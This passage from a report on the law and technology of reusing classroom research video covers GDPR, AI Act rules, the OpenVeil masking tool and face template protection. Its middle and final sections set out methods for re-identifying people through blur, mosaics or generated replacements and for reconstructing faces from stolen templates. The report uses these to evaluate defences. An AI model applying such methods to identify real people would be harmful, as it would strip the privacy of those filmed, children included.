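Suppose the police suspect a former pupil of robbery and want the recordings to find out who sat with him. They can't rely on the research presumption, but Article 6(4) allows a new purpose without the compatibility test if EU or national law authorises it as a necessary and proportionate way to pursue an aim such as investigating crime. The university should therefore ask which legal provision or court order supports the request, and hand over no more than it covers.

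Once the police have the file, Directive (EU) 2016/680 applies. It permits biometric identification only when strictly necessary and with safeguards, and in most cases only if a law authorises it. The CNIL's decision on BriefCam applied the French version of this rule. In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the strict necessity test in a Bulgarian case and ruled that police could not systematically take biometric and genetic data from everyone accused of an intentional offence. Searching 40 children's faces to trace one boy's friends would be hard to defend when a teacher could name them. A search for a missing child whose life was in danger would be much easier to justify.

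### When a company wants to train a model

A software company might ask to use the same 12 lessons to train a commercial product. The EDPB requires the compatibility test when data collected for research are used for another purpose, and this request would probably fail it. Parents who helped a university study teaching would not expect a company to train its product on recordings of their children.

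The company could instead present the project as research. One of the EDPB's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes the results. The project qualifies as research even though the company may later use the findings commercially, so neither the university that supplies the data nor the company that receives them has to do the compatibility test.

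The company would still need a legal basis, most likely its own legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November 2026, set three conditions for relying on it, all of which the company must meet. Its interest must be lawful and clearly stated, there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it that works as well, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The second condition is a problem for the company because recordings of consenting adults might serve as well as recordings of schoolchildren. The GDPR's wording of the third condition specifically mentions children.

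Whether Article 9 applies can also depend on what the model learns. A model that recognises group work or silent reading could avoid Article 9, because it may never need to tell pupils apart. A model that learns to match faces does need to tell them apart, and the company's legitimate interest is not an exception under Article 9.

If the company collected classroom videos from the internet, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) would apply instead. Under this draft, companies should consider synthetic data before they collect personal data, and should filter out sensitive categories.

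### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates the software as well as the use of the data. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. A developer that scraped school websites to build a searchable gallery of faces would break this rule, whatever legal basis it claimed under the GDPR. The ban would not cover the company's request for 12 lessons from one university, because the request involves no scraping.

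Article 5 also bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces when the emotions are inferred from biometric data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices give software that infers pupils' interest and attention as an example. Some of the classroom studies described earlier tried to measure something very similar. The ban does not cover a face filter alone, because recognising which pupil is speaking doesn't involve inferring an emotion.

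Article 2(6) has a narrow exemption for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory's own experimental program for measuring boredom can therefore fall outside the ban, at least until a teacher starts using its results. A commercial product does not become exempt when a researcher buys it. Another exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

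The best-known rule concerns live remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. Article 5 bans the police from using it in publicly accessible places except to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious offences. Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority, which in an emergency can follow within 24 hours. The country must also have passed its own law permitting such use. Identification still counts as live if processing is slightly delayed, so the police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay. The ban covers only law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers is subject to the GDPR instead.

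Article 26(10) covers searches of stored footage, such as the one with BriefCam. Police searching for a suspect will need approval beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a potential suspect for the first time based on facts directly linked to the offence. The article will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

These rules do not apply yet. They are among the duties for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until then, police searches of stored footage depend on national law and the 2016 directive.

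The delay also affects the pupils. Software that finds them by comparing their faces with a gallery fits the Act's definition of remote biometric identification, and such systems are generally high-risk. From December 2027, the supplier would have to document and test its product, and nobody could normally act on a match until two competent people had confirmed it separately.

### Changes under negotiation

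A second set of amendments, also called the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR itself but is not yet law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to decide its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

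| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR rules on purpose, consent, biometric data and research | In force |
| AI Act bans on face scraping, emotion recognition in schools and most live police use | In force |
| AI Act rules on searching stored footage by face | From 2 December 2027 |
| EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest | Final |
| EDPB guidelines on research | Consultation draft |
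| A GDPR definition of research and a new article on AI | Proposed |

The proposed article on AI, now numbered 88bis, would allow companies to develop and operate AI systems with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen notes that many companies already do this, though the law on it is disputed. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. The text keeps people's right to object, but noyb replies that they already have it.

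The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets despite efforts to keep them out. A company that collects faces to recognise them would have difficulty using this exception. Another proposed exception would allow identity checks using biometric data under the sole control of the person concerned, such as a face stored on their own phone, but would not cover a gallery on a university server.

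### Britain, the United States and China

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The UK regulator's guidance, *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (ICO, 2026), updated on 18 November 2026, explains that scientific research now covers anything that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not, and that people can consent to broader areas of research.

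The Act is stricter than EU law on one point, although it sounds looser. An organisation that collected data on the basis of consent generally can't use the research presumption to justify a new purpose and has to ask again. A British team that had relied on consent for its filming would therefore have to go back to the families, unlike one that had relied on its university's public task. British law also lets researchers process biometric data without consent if the research is in the public interest and has safeguards.

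American research ethics rules give university review boards more discretion. The federal Common Rule covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct, and many universities apply it more widely. Under the rule, footage is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out who is in it. A board can waive consent for a new study of old recordings if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't harm people's rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. A board should refuse the waiver if it thinks the 40 families would be easy to contact. The rule also requires federal agencies to reconsider at least every four years what counts as identifiable, which is sensible given how much face recognition has improved.

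Illinois goes further than any other American state in letting people enforce their own rights. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to explain in writing why it is scanning someone's face and how long it will keep the data, and to obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a software company that scanned the 40 pupils without releases could owe $40,000 or $200,000. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about templates it had made from photographs that users had uploaded to share with friends. Much like the face filter, this put old pictures to a new use. The law exempts state and local government, so it would not bind a public school or university.

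China's rules on face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. They require a specific purpose and real necessity, separate consent where an organisation relies on consent, parental consent for children under 14, and an impact assessment. Organisations may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method works, and must register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people. The rules do not apply to face recognition research or algorithm training, which the company in the example has in mind. China's general privacy law still covers these activities, and it limits the use of images from cameras in public places to public security unless the person separately consents to another use.

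### Does the research exception weaken purpose limitation?

The campaign group EDRi (2026) argues that the proposed GDPR amendments together make it easier to relabel the reuse of data as scientific research or AI development. The current rules already have part of this weakness, because once a project counts as research, nobody has to check whether it fits the original purpose, even when one organisation passes the data to another. If EU law had governed the Duke recordings, each laboratory that received a copy, including a surveillance company's, could have argued that its published tracking papers met most of the EDPB's six indicators.

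The safeguards in Article 89 are meant to prevent this, and some could. The EDPB describes an education agency that lets approved researchers analyse pupils' records remotely but not download them. That arrangement would have stopped Duke's footage from spreading. But the researchers decide which safeguards are appropriate, so a careless team may choose weak ones, and nobody may notice until the data have spread.

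When face templates are used, Article 9 protects people more than purpose limitation does, because it also applies to research. The research exception to purpose limitation therefore weakens protection most where no templates are involved, as with footage of people's movements or searches by clothing.

The Commission's proposed definition of research would probably make things worse. As quoted in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), it includes technological development and demonstration, allows commercial aims, and requires a contribution to knowledge and adherence to ethical standards. Unlike the EDPB's indicators, it doesn't mention a systematic method, independence or results that others can check. Europe's data protection authorities want the definition to include all three, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Of the two members of the European Parliament leading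 the negotiations, Marina Kaljurand would confine research to autonomous work in the public interest, while Aura Salla prefers the OECD's broader template for research and development. Some other members want the definition to state that training AI can be research, and others want to exclude it.

Researchers reply that strict rules already block useful science. The law firm DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the life sciences sector has long seen data protection as a constraint. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, worries in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* about a definition of research that favours practical applications over basic and exploratory work. Wyber, who represents researchers and libraries, says that without any definition, courts and regulators would have to decide case by case what counts as research, leaving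 researchers with the uncertainty they already face.

Asking for consent again can also bias the results. If the families of the quietest pupils are the least likely to answer a letter, a study of participation would lose the children it most needs to include. A thirty-year archive of recordings of people, similar in length to the Bossou archive, might include thousands of participants whom nobody can find.

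The reply is persuasive for archives like that, and a national research law with independent ethics review can already replace consent. It is much weaker for the 40 pupils, because the team knows the school and the names, and two years later most of the families probably still live nearby. Writing to them would take a few weeks, and the letter would reach the parents who agreed to the filming only because they thought it was about the teacher.

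## OpenVeil: hiding people before research video is shared

A team that can't get new consent from everyone in its recordings may still be able to share the recordings if it hides the people first. This is easiest when the study is about something else, as with wildlife camera archives that include people recorded by accident. In *OpenVeil*, Yang and Hostens (2026) describe an open-source program they built at Cornell University to mask people in videos of calves.

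The cameras recorded calves playing in barns on two Dutch dairy farms, but they also filmed the staff and visitors who came in to feed, clean and check the animals. The dataset has 1,173 videos, totaling 651 hours and 50.8 million frames. Looking at each frame for 0.6 seconds would take a person more than 8,000 hours, so software had to do most of the searching for people.

### Two models and a human reviewer

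A person detector draws boxes around possible people and gives each box a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a box counts as a person. In a barn no threshold works well, because one low enough to detect a worker visible only as a pair of boots behind a pen wall also hides calves that look like crouching workers.

OpenVeil therefore uses two models. The first, Grounding DINO, finds objects that match words typed by the user. Yang and Hostens typed "worker", "person", "cow" and "calf". The animal words gave the model another label for animal-shaped boxes. They kept every box that scored at least 0.05 as a worker or person, a threshold so low that, used alone, it put at least one false box on every ordinary frame.

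The second model processes each box separately and rejects it if the estimated probability that it shows a person is below 0.10. Yang and Hostens trained the model on 50,756 pictures cut from the barn footage, only 1,444 of which showed people. Training took 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

People were rare in the barns, so the detector didn't need to check every frame. By day it checked one frame per second. When it found someone, it went back to the last frame without a person and checked five frames per second until it had found nobody for two seconds. At night it checked one frame every five seconds. In total it ran on about 5% of the frames.

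Detection produces a table of boxes and leaves the video unchanged. A person then reviews some random frames and the frames where errors are most likely, such as those with the largest masks or with boxes just below the second model's threshold. The reviewer can accept or delete a box with one key, and the pictures stay on the reviewer's own computer.

Finally, the program enlarges each person's box by 20% of its width and height on every side and covers it with a mosaic. To do this, it divides the picture into a grid about 36 squares high and fills every square that touches an enlarged box with that square's average colour. It keeps the mosaic in place for two seconds before and after each detection. In a pilot, the longest gap between two detections of the same person was 3.4 seconds.

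Yang and Hostens measured the effect of these margins on 145 people in clips chosen to be difficult. They counted a person as covered if the mask hid at least 90% of the box around them. Without margins, the program covered 120 people. Enlarging the boxes raised this to 137, extending them in time to 136, and doing both to 140.

### Why missing a person is worse than hiding a calf

A researcher can usually leave out the few seconds in which a false box hides part of a calf. But if OpenVeil misses a person, the unmasked footage is published with the dataset, and nobody can recall the copies, as Duke found with DukeMTMC. A single unmasked frame may also identify someone for the rest of a visit, because the viewer can follow the mosaic from then on.

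Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) made the same choice in *Generative Video Anonymization*, with video from camera glasses worn in a Vienna museum. Their software had to distinguish visitors from people in paintings. When the classification was uncertain, they masked the figure.

This principle has limits, since masking everything would leave nothing to study. In the barn pilot, Yang and Hostens tried permanent masks over the walkways, but the mosaic then covered 32.4% of the picture area. In the published dataset, 6.8% of video frames contain a mosaic. The two-second margin may still be longer than necessary, since a one-second margin covered the same number of people in the difficult clips, with about 40% less mosaic on frames that showed nobody.

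### What the farm test found

One of OpenVeil's developers checked 731 frames from videos set aside for testing and drew a box around every person. OpenVeil covered all 172 people in these frames. It also drew a false box on an estimated 3.3% of ordinary frames.

Yang and Hostens then ran other detectors at thresholds that gave no more false boxes than OpenVeil. The best alternative, a standard detector retrained on the barn footage, covered 126 of the 172 people. Grounding DINO without the second model covered 71. A face detector found only 66 people's faces, even at a very low threshold, because many people were turned away or partly hidden. Drawing a body-sized box around each detected face covered at most 34 people.

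The logged human review of 3,194 frames took about 2.4 hours. The reviewer removed 1,763 of the 6,362 proposed boxes and added only 18, which suggests that the second model still let through many false alarms but that few people in the reviewed frames lacked a box.

The main weakness of the test is that the reviewer drew the test's boxes while looking at OpenVeil's proposals. Of the 172 boxes, 168 were Grounding DINO candidates. The count leaves out anyone both the software and the reviewer missed. The result is good evidence that the second model rarely rejects a person the first has found, but much weaker evidence that the first finds everybody. A better test would have someone draw the boxes without seeing any proposals.

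The comparison also favours OpenVeil because the boxes have the shapes that Grounding DINO draws. At a very low threshold, the retrained detector covered only 127 people by the 90% rule, but its boxes covered at least half of 163 people. Most of its misses left only part of a person uncovered, but an uncovered head is still a serious failure.

Even if the reviewer had seen everyone, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.7%, at 95% confidence, with no misses found among 172 people. Those people appear in only 52 frames, and people in the same frame are not independent tests, so counting frames instead of people raises the limit to 5.6%.

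OpenVeil is almost untested on night footage, since none of the 217 infrared frames in the test showed a person. Checking one frame every five seconds at night also covered only 82.2% of the boxes that a much denser search produced. OpenVeil's default setting now searches as often at night as during the day.

Teams with other footage can't rely on the 3.3% false-box rate. Yang and Hostens tried several ways of choosing the second model's threshold. All covered at least 170 of the 172 people, but the share of frames with a false box ranged from 1.5% to 100%. They advise each team to review some of its own frames, set a new threshold and retrain the second model if necessary.

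OpenVeil doesn't remove sound, file metadata or text in the picture. The barn cameras print the date and time on every frame, so someone with the staff rota could guess who is behind a mosaic. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, labelled OpenVeil's training frames before a human reviewed them. Claude runs on outside servers, so a team that copied this step with classroom video would send unmasked pictures of children to another company.

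### How software recognises people with blurred faces

Blurring faces is the usual way to protect people in published video, and YouTube has offered it since 2012. Psychologists had already found that viewers could recognise famous people in some blurred film clips, and more easily than in still pictures.

Software can identify blurred faces that people cannot recognise. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained neural networks on pictures obscured in the same way as the ones they wanted to identify. The networks learned how each person's face looks when obscured, without restoring the original, so the method works only if the attacker has clear photographs of the possible people. With faces that YouTube had blurred, the network picked the right one of 40 people 57.75% of the time, while the researchers could not recognise anyone.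 With mosaicked faces of 530 celebrities, it was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the original pictures and 0.19% for guessing.

*Faceless Person Recognition* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether software could recognise people in photographs from online albums after their heads were completely blacked out. The software had about ten labelled pictures of each person. When all the pictures came from the same event, it recognised 91.5% of people with visible heads and 80.9% with blacked-out heads, using their bodies, clothes and surroundings. Across different days, the rate fell from 47.4% with visible heads to 14.7% with blacked-out ones, still about three times the result of always guessing the most common person. Blacking out faces therefore does little to stop someone from following a pupil through one lesson, but makes it much harder to find the same pupil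 a week later.

Blurring can also be partly reversed. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, start with random noise and adjust it until blurring it gives the published picture. If y is the published picture and G is the blurring program, they look for the picture x that minimises

‖y − G(x)‖

This works because blurring spreads the details over neighbouring pixels but keeps most of them. A coarse mosaic discards the details, so a huge number of different pictures produce the same squares and the search cannot identify the original.

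Mahloujifar and colleagues tested this on licence plates and digits because identifying real people would have violated their privacy. A plate-reading program got 35% of the characters right on lightly blurred plates and 88% after the attack reversed the blurring. With a mosaic of four by four squares, it got 24.6% both before and after the attack, barely more than the 22% it scored on plates reduced to a single colour. The attack assumes that the attacker knows which blurring program and settings the publisher used, which is realistic when a team publishes its code.

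The number of squares explains most of why software recognised mosaicked celebrities but could not reverse a mosaic of licence plates. McPherson and colleagues used faces 224 pixels wide and squares 16 pixels wide, which left 14 × 14 = 196 squares on each face. With OpenVeil's grid, a person as tall as the whole picture would be 36 squares high and their head only four or five, which leaves little of the face. But the squares keep average colours, so a red jacket may still show as a red patch. Yang and Hostens measured whether the mosaic covers people, but not whether software can recognise them through it.

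### Generated people

Some newer programs replace each person with an artificial one. Chen and colleagues cut the people out of a video, leaving grey shapes, and write a description of someone with a different age, build, skin tone and outfit. A video model then fills the shapes with a person who matches the description and moves in a similar way to the original. *ReGenHuman* (2026) takes a similar approach and notes that tools which change only faces leave bodies recognisable.

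Chen and colleagues compared these methods on 50 short clips. They took pictures of a person from the first 40% of an original clip and had software search for that person in the last 40% of all the altered clips, so the software could not match the same moment. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. The last column shows how closely an action recognition program's results for the altered clip matched its results for the original, where 100% means no change.

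| Treatment of people | Recognised by appearance | Recognised by gait | People still detected | Agreement on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 83.0% | – | – |
| New face only | 97.5% | 76.6% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| Blur over the whole body | 78.7% | 61.7% | 81.3% | 55.8% |
| Grey fill over the whole body | 6.1% | 21.3% | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Generated person, *ReGenHuman* | 63.8% | 70.2% | 91.9% | 77.6% |
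| Generated person, Chen and colleagues | 24.5% | 42.6% | 89.5% | 60.7% |

Replacing faces gave no protection against software that recognises people by their bodies and clothes, and even blurring the whole body helped little. Grey fill hid people best but removed most of what a study of behaviour would need. Of the two programs that generate people, *ReGenHuman* preserved movements better but left people much easier to recognise. How someone moves is part of what identifies them, and Chen and colleagues accept that preserving an action also preserves some of the person's gait.

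Their 24.5% estimate of the risk may also be too low, because they used existing recognition software and did not train any on the altered videos, which they name as the next step.

Replacing people with generated ones is particularly dangerous for research because the video still looks like ordinary footage. A researcher measuring smiles in it would be measuring a face the software made up. Yang and Hostens chose a mosaic partly to avoid adding content that was never recorded.

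### Pose data without pictures

Researchers can also publish only the positions of people's joints over time, which form a moving stick figure. These data leave out faces, clothes and the room, but still show limb lengths and style of movement. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) uses these data alone to match people after they change clothes, yet recommends the data partly on privacy grounds.

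In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) used joint positions to identify which of 40 people was in a recording, and were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They then built a program that shifts the joints slightly in each frame to hide identity while keeping the action recognisable.

Identification software trained on ordinary joint data identified only 10.4% of the recordings masked by the program. But an attacker who has the program can run known recordings through it and train on the results. This raised the share identified to 43.4%, and the strongest attack reached 49.3%. Carr and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the leak but does not make the data anonymous. Research teams should therefore check whether a new masking method has been tested against software trained on masked data.

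The altered joints also made action recognition less accurate for honest users. Software trained on them recognised 83.9% of actions, compared with 89.1% for the original data. Existing software that had not been trained on altered joints recognised only 37.0%, so every user would need to retrain their software.

### What research each method destroys

*How Private is Private?* sorts the information in a face into three levels. The first is what anyone can see, such as age and expression. The second is small movements, such as changes in gaze. The third is signals invisible to the eye, such as the pulse, which software can measure from tiny changes in skin colour. One method it tested kept the first two levels but destroyed the pulse signal. A method that made faces look noisy preserved the pulse better than one whose changes nobody could see. The paper's survey of more than 100 papers found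 over 60 datasets and 20 measures in use, so a claim that one method preserves more than another often can't be checked.

The table applies these findings to studies that use video. The entries are rough, and a team would need to test its own measurements before and after masking.

| What the study measures | Mosaic over the body | Generated people | Joint positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of animals or use of equipment | Kept, except behind the mosaic | Mostly kept | Lost |
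| Who raises a hand or stands up | Mostly lost | Partly kept | Kept |
| Where someone looks | Lost | Unreliable | Mostly lost |
| Expression or pulse | Lost | Unreliable | Lost |
| The same person in a later session | Lost | Lost if the generated person changes | Often possible, for attackers as well |

The mosaic suited the calf videos because the people in the barn were not being studied. In the study of 40 pupils, it would hide nearly everything the team wanted to study. Pupils sit close together, so the mosaic boxes, enlarged by 20% and held for two seconds, would merge and cover most of the room. OpenVeil would be useful there only for hiding a few people, such as a visiting parent, or for a study of the teaching materials.

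Studies of people need tools with more options. *MaskAnyone Toolkit* (2024), for example, is meant for the social and behavioural sciences and lets researchers adjust how they hide people. It also masks audio, which matters in a classroom because classmates can recognise a voice.

### Linking sessions before masking people

Masking that works well also stops researchers from following a participant between sessions. If software can't match a grey figure in lesson one to the same pupil in lesson eight, a researcher can't use the videos to check whether that pupil became more talkative. A method that lets researchers match the figures also lets anyone else with the data do so.

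Some masking methods leave such a link by accident. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) found that several face-changing programs alter each person's features consistently, so the person gets much the same new face in every photograph. With one of these programs, searching with an altered picture returned another altered picture of the same person as the top result 91.7% of the time. Although the real face is gone, anyone who learns who a person is in one recording can use the altered face to find them in the others.

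The team can instead link people across sessions first and mask them afterwards. In the classroom study, someone who knows the pupils would first mark those who refused and any visitors, and the team would mask them before running the face filter. The team would then link the remaining pupils across the 12 lessons, check the links, and replace each pupil's name with a study code such as P07. It would record what each pupil did and when under that code, for example that P07 spoke for 40 seconds in lesson three. Finally, it would mask everyone and share the videos with the table of codes.

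Measuring before masking preserves the answer to the original question, and other teams can reanalyse the table of measurements without seeing a face. But they can't answer questions that need data nobody recorded. If the table lists who spoke but not who looked at whom, they can't work out the latter from video in which a mosaic hides the faces. The original team therefore has to decide what to measure before it masks the video, or keep the original videos under strict access rules, where they could still leak.

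Mistakes in the links become permanent as well. If the face filter confused two pupils, nobody outside the team could tell from the masked video that P07 in lesson five was a different child. The team should correct the links while the faces are still visible and publish the error rate it found in a sample.

Codes also don't make the pupils anonymous. Suppose ten of the 40 pupils each missed exactly two of the 12 lessons, at random. There are 66 possible pairs of lessons, so each of these pupils has a (65/66)^9, or 87%, chance that none of the other nine missed the same two. A classmate who remembers a pupil's two absences could probably find that pupil's code and read the rest of the record. To reduce this risk, the team can publish videos with a new code for each lesson and give the table that connects the codes only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

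A team that expects to need the faces again could use reversible masking. In *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models*, Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025) use a secret key to alter a face so that only someone with the right key can restore it. They tested the method on face photographs, not on hours of classroom video. Reversible masking would let the team check a disputed link years later, but anyone who stole the key could restore every pupil's face, so the team would have to guard it as carefully as the original recordings.

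## Storing face templates so that they cannot be reused

A face filter needs a gallery of stored face templates, which is easy to copy. *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to protect such galleries, gives the size of a million ordinary templates as 2 GB, or about 2 KB each. The templates of a class of 40 would take up about 80 KB, which is less than a typical phone photograph and small enough to email. A research team can reduce this risk by keeping few templates, keeping them for a short time, and storing them in a form that is useless outside the study.

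### A gallery for 36 pupils

Suppose 36 of the 40 families agree to face matching. The team masks the other four pupils and any visitors, then computes a template from a few pictures of each of the 36 and adds it to the gallery under the pupil's study code. The school office keeps the list linking codes to names on a different computer. Loading the school's identity card photographs would be quicker, but it would enrol the four pupils whose families refused.

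Matching runs offline on the team's computer, one lesson at a time. The software keeps each track's template only in working memory and erases it after comparing it with the 36 entries. It records the code, the lesson and the start and end times for each match, and nothing for unknown faces. The team has to switch off any function that groups unknown faces, because it would build a second gallery of people who never agreed to be in one.

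Software that discards unmatched faces at once may also discard the face of an enrolled pupil who was looking down. If it misses 5% of the 432 pupil-lessons, the record will have about 22 gaps. A coder can fill them by watching the video, but only before the team deletes it.

| What the team holds | When to delete it | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Template of a face that matches nobody | Within seconds | Nobody agreed to its use |
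| Templates of enrolled pupils' tracks | After each lesson's matching | The record of times replaces them |
| Gallery and the pictures used to make it | Two weeks after the last lesson | The team needs them to correct wrong links |
| List connecting codes with names | When the right to withdraw ends | Without it, nobody can find a pupil's data |
| Unmasked video | On a date given in the consent form | Anyone who has it can make new templates |

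Backups can outlast all of these dates, so the team can keep the project on an encrypted disk from the first day and back up only the encrypted version. Destroying the encryption key then makes every backup unreadable, including any that people have forgotten. A file that a team member copied off the disk after unlocking it would still be readable. Some programs also leave cropped faces in temporary folders. The team can check for this before filming any pupils by recording its own members, running the whole procedure and searching the disk for leftover files.

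### Irreversible, unlinkable and renewable

A short deletion schedule doesn't help a study that follows children for ten years and needs its gallery throughout. Such a study also needs template protection, which means storing templates in an altered form that still allows matching. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the main standard for this, ISO/IEC 24745. Kim and colleagues explain its three requirements for protected templates:

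- Irreversibility: nobody can feasibly work out facial information from a protected template.
- Unlinkability: comparing two protected templates of one person gives no useful information, so nobody can tell that they show the same face.
- Renewability, also called revocability: the operator can replace a protected template with a new one from the same face without losing security, much as a bank replaces a stolen card.

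An ordinary face template meets none of these requirements. Attackers can reconstruct a face image from it, any two templates from the same algorithm can be compared, and a new template of the same face is nearly identical to the old one.

### Two keys for one face

Some systems meet the second and third requirements by scrambling each template with a secret key. A new key gives a new template, and each study can have its own key. A real template has several hundred numbers, but four are enough to show how this works.

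Suppose two studies photograph the same pupil on different days. Key A takes the third, first, fourth and second numbers of a template, in that order, and changes the sign of the first and last results. Key B takes the first, third, second and fourth numbers and changes the sign of the first two results.

| | Ordinary template | Scrambled with key A | Scrambled with key B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4) | (−0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
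| Second picture | (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.7, 0.1, −0.5) | (−0.7, −0.5, 0.5, 0.1) |

Each list has a length of 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching positions. For the ordinary templates it is 0.56 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.98, a strong match. A study that scrambles both pictures with key A gets the same score:

(−0.4)(−0.5) + (0.8)(0.7) + (0.2)(0.1) + (−0.4)(−0.5) = 0.98

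Now suppose that someone steals both galleries and compares the first picture under key A with the second under key B:

(−0.4)(−0.7) + (0.8)(−0.5) + (0.2)(0.5) + (−0.4)(0.1) = −0.06

Each study can use its own key to rearrange the numbers in its face templates. Matching within a study loses no accuracy, because the key rearranges every template in the same way. With 512 numbers, two templates of one face under unrelated keys will usually have a similarity score within about 0.1 of zero, so they would look like different people to a thief who compared them.

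With four numbers there are only 384 such keys, so a thief could try them all. Real systems have far too many keys for that, but anyone with the key can reverse the scrambling. Scrambling also preserves the similarities among the people in a gallery. If P07 and P21 are sisters and score unusually high against each other in one study, they will do so in any other study that enrols them, and a thief could use a few such patterns to match up the two galleries. Giving each pupil a separate key prevents this. The software then has to scramble each new face 36 times, once with each pupil's key, which takes almost no time.

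To make templates harder to reverse, a system has to discard some information, which lowers accuracy. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) describes a method for smart cards that compresses a template, applies a rotation that can differ for each application, and keeps only whether each resulting number is positive or negative, leaving 64 or 128 bits. In a test on 412 pictures of 55 people, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%, the 128-bit version recognised 65.5% of genuine pairs and the 64-bit version 70.9%. The longer template should have done better, so the test was probably too small to separate them. If those rates held in the classroom, the software would miss between 126 and 149 of the 432 pupil-lessons, far too many for a study of individual pupils.

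### Matching on encrypted templates

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of this loss. It lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them: adding an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 4 gives an encrypted 7. A similarity score is a sum of products, so a computer can also calculate it from encrypted templates. However, the calculation has been slow. Kim and colleagues estimated that one early method would need more than three days to compare a single face with a million encrypted templates.

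IDFace avoids multiplication, the slow step in comparing encrypted templates. It takes the 341 of a template's 512 numbers that are furthest from zero and replaces the positive ones with 1 and the negative ones with −1. It sets the rest to 0. Multiplying by 1, −1 or 0 only means adding, subtracting or skipping, which is fast even on encrypted numbers.

Two computers split the work, and neither has to decrypt the stored templates. The first holds the encrypted gallery, calculates an encrypted score for every entry and sends the scores to the second, which holds the secret key. The second decrypts the scores and reports the best match if its score is above the threshold.

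On an ordinary desktop processor, IDFace searched a million encrypted templates in 0.126 to 0.753 seconds, depending on how much accuracy the user gave up. An unprotected search took 0.063 seconds, and an earlier encrypted method, HERS, took 48.9 seconds. The encrypted gallery needed 4.1 to 6.6 GB, compared with 2 GB unencrypted. Kim and colleagues measured these times with random numbers instead of real templates, which should make little difference because the computer performs the same operations either way.

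On a difficult public test set of real faces, at a false match rate of 0.1%, the unprotected software recognised 98.39% of genuine pairs. IDFace recognised 98.27% at its slowest setting and 97.78% at its fastest. For the 432 pupil-lessons, this would mean about 7 misses without protection and between 7 and 10 with it. The slowest setting would be fast enough for a small study. At that setting, IDFace handles 20,480 templates in one batch, so a search of 36 templates would take roughly 0.015 seconds, and matching one track per pupil per lesson would take about six seconds.

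The encryption protects the gallery only from someone who doesn't have the secret key. If the team keeps the key and the encrypted templates on one laptop, a thief gets both. The key should therefore be on a separate device, ideally kept by someone outside the team. IDFace also leaves each new face's template unencrypted while it searches, so an intruder on the matching computer could collect these templates. Kim and colleagues consider it excessive to encrypt them when the goal is safe storage.

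Encryption also doesn't stop people who are allowed to use the system from reusing the templates. A team with the key could compare next year's recordings, or a video from the school gate, with the same gallery and find the same 36 pupils. Only deleting the gallery or the key prevents this.

### Turning a template back into a face

To reconstruct a face, an attacker runs many other people's pictures through the same recognition software and collects the resulting templates. The attacker then trains a second network to turn templates back into pictures and gives it the stolen template. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes that the attacker has one leaked template and does not know how the software works internally. The training pictures can come from the internet or from an image generator. *LBFTI* (2026) lists database leaks, insiders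 and intercepted transmissions as ways to obtain the template.

These attacks succeed when face recognition software accepts the reconstructed picture as the real person. *LBFTI* also tests this on recognition software that was not used in training. That test matters most for the pupils, because a stolen template works only with the algorithm that made it, while a thief can submit a reconstructed picture to any face search. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-FTI*, sharpened the reconstructed eyes, noses and mouths and found that their pictures fooled other recognition systems more often than those from earlier attacks.

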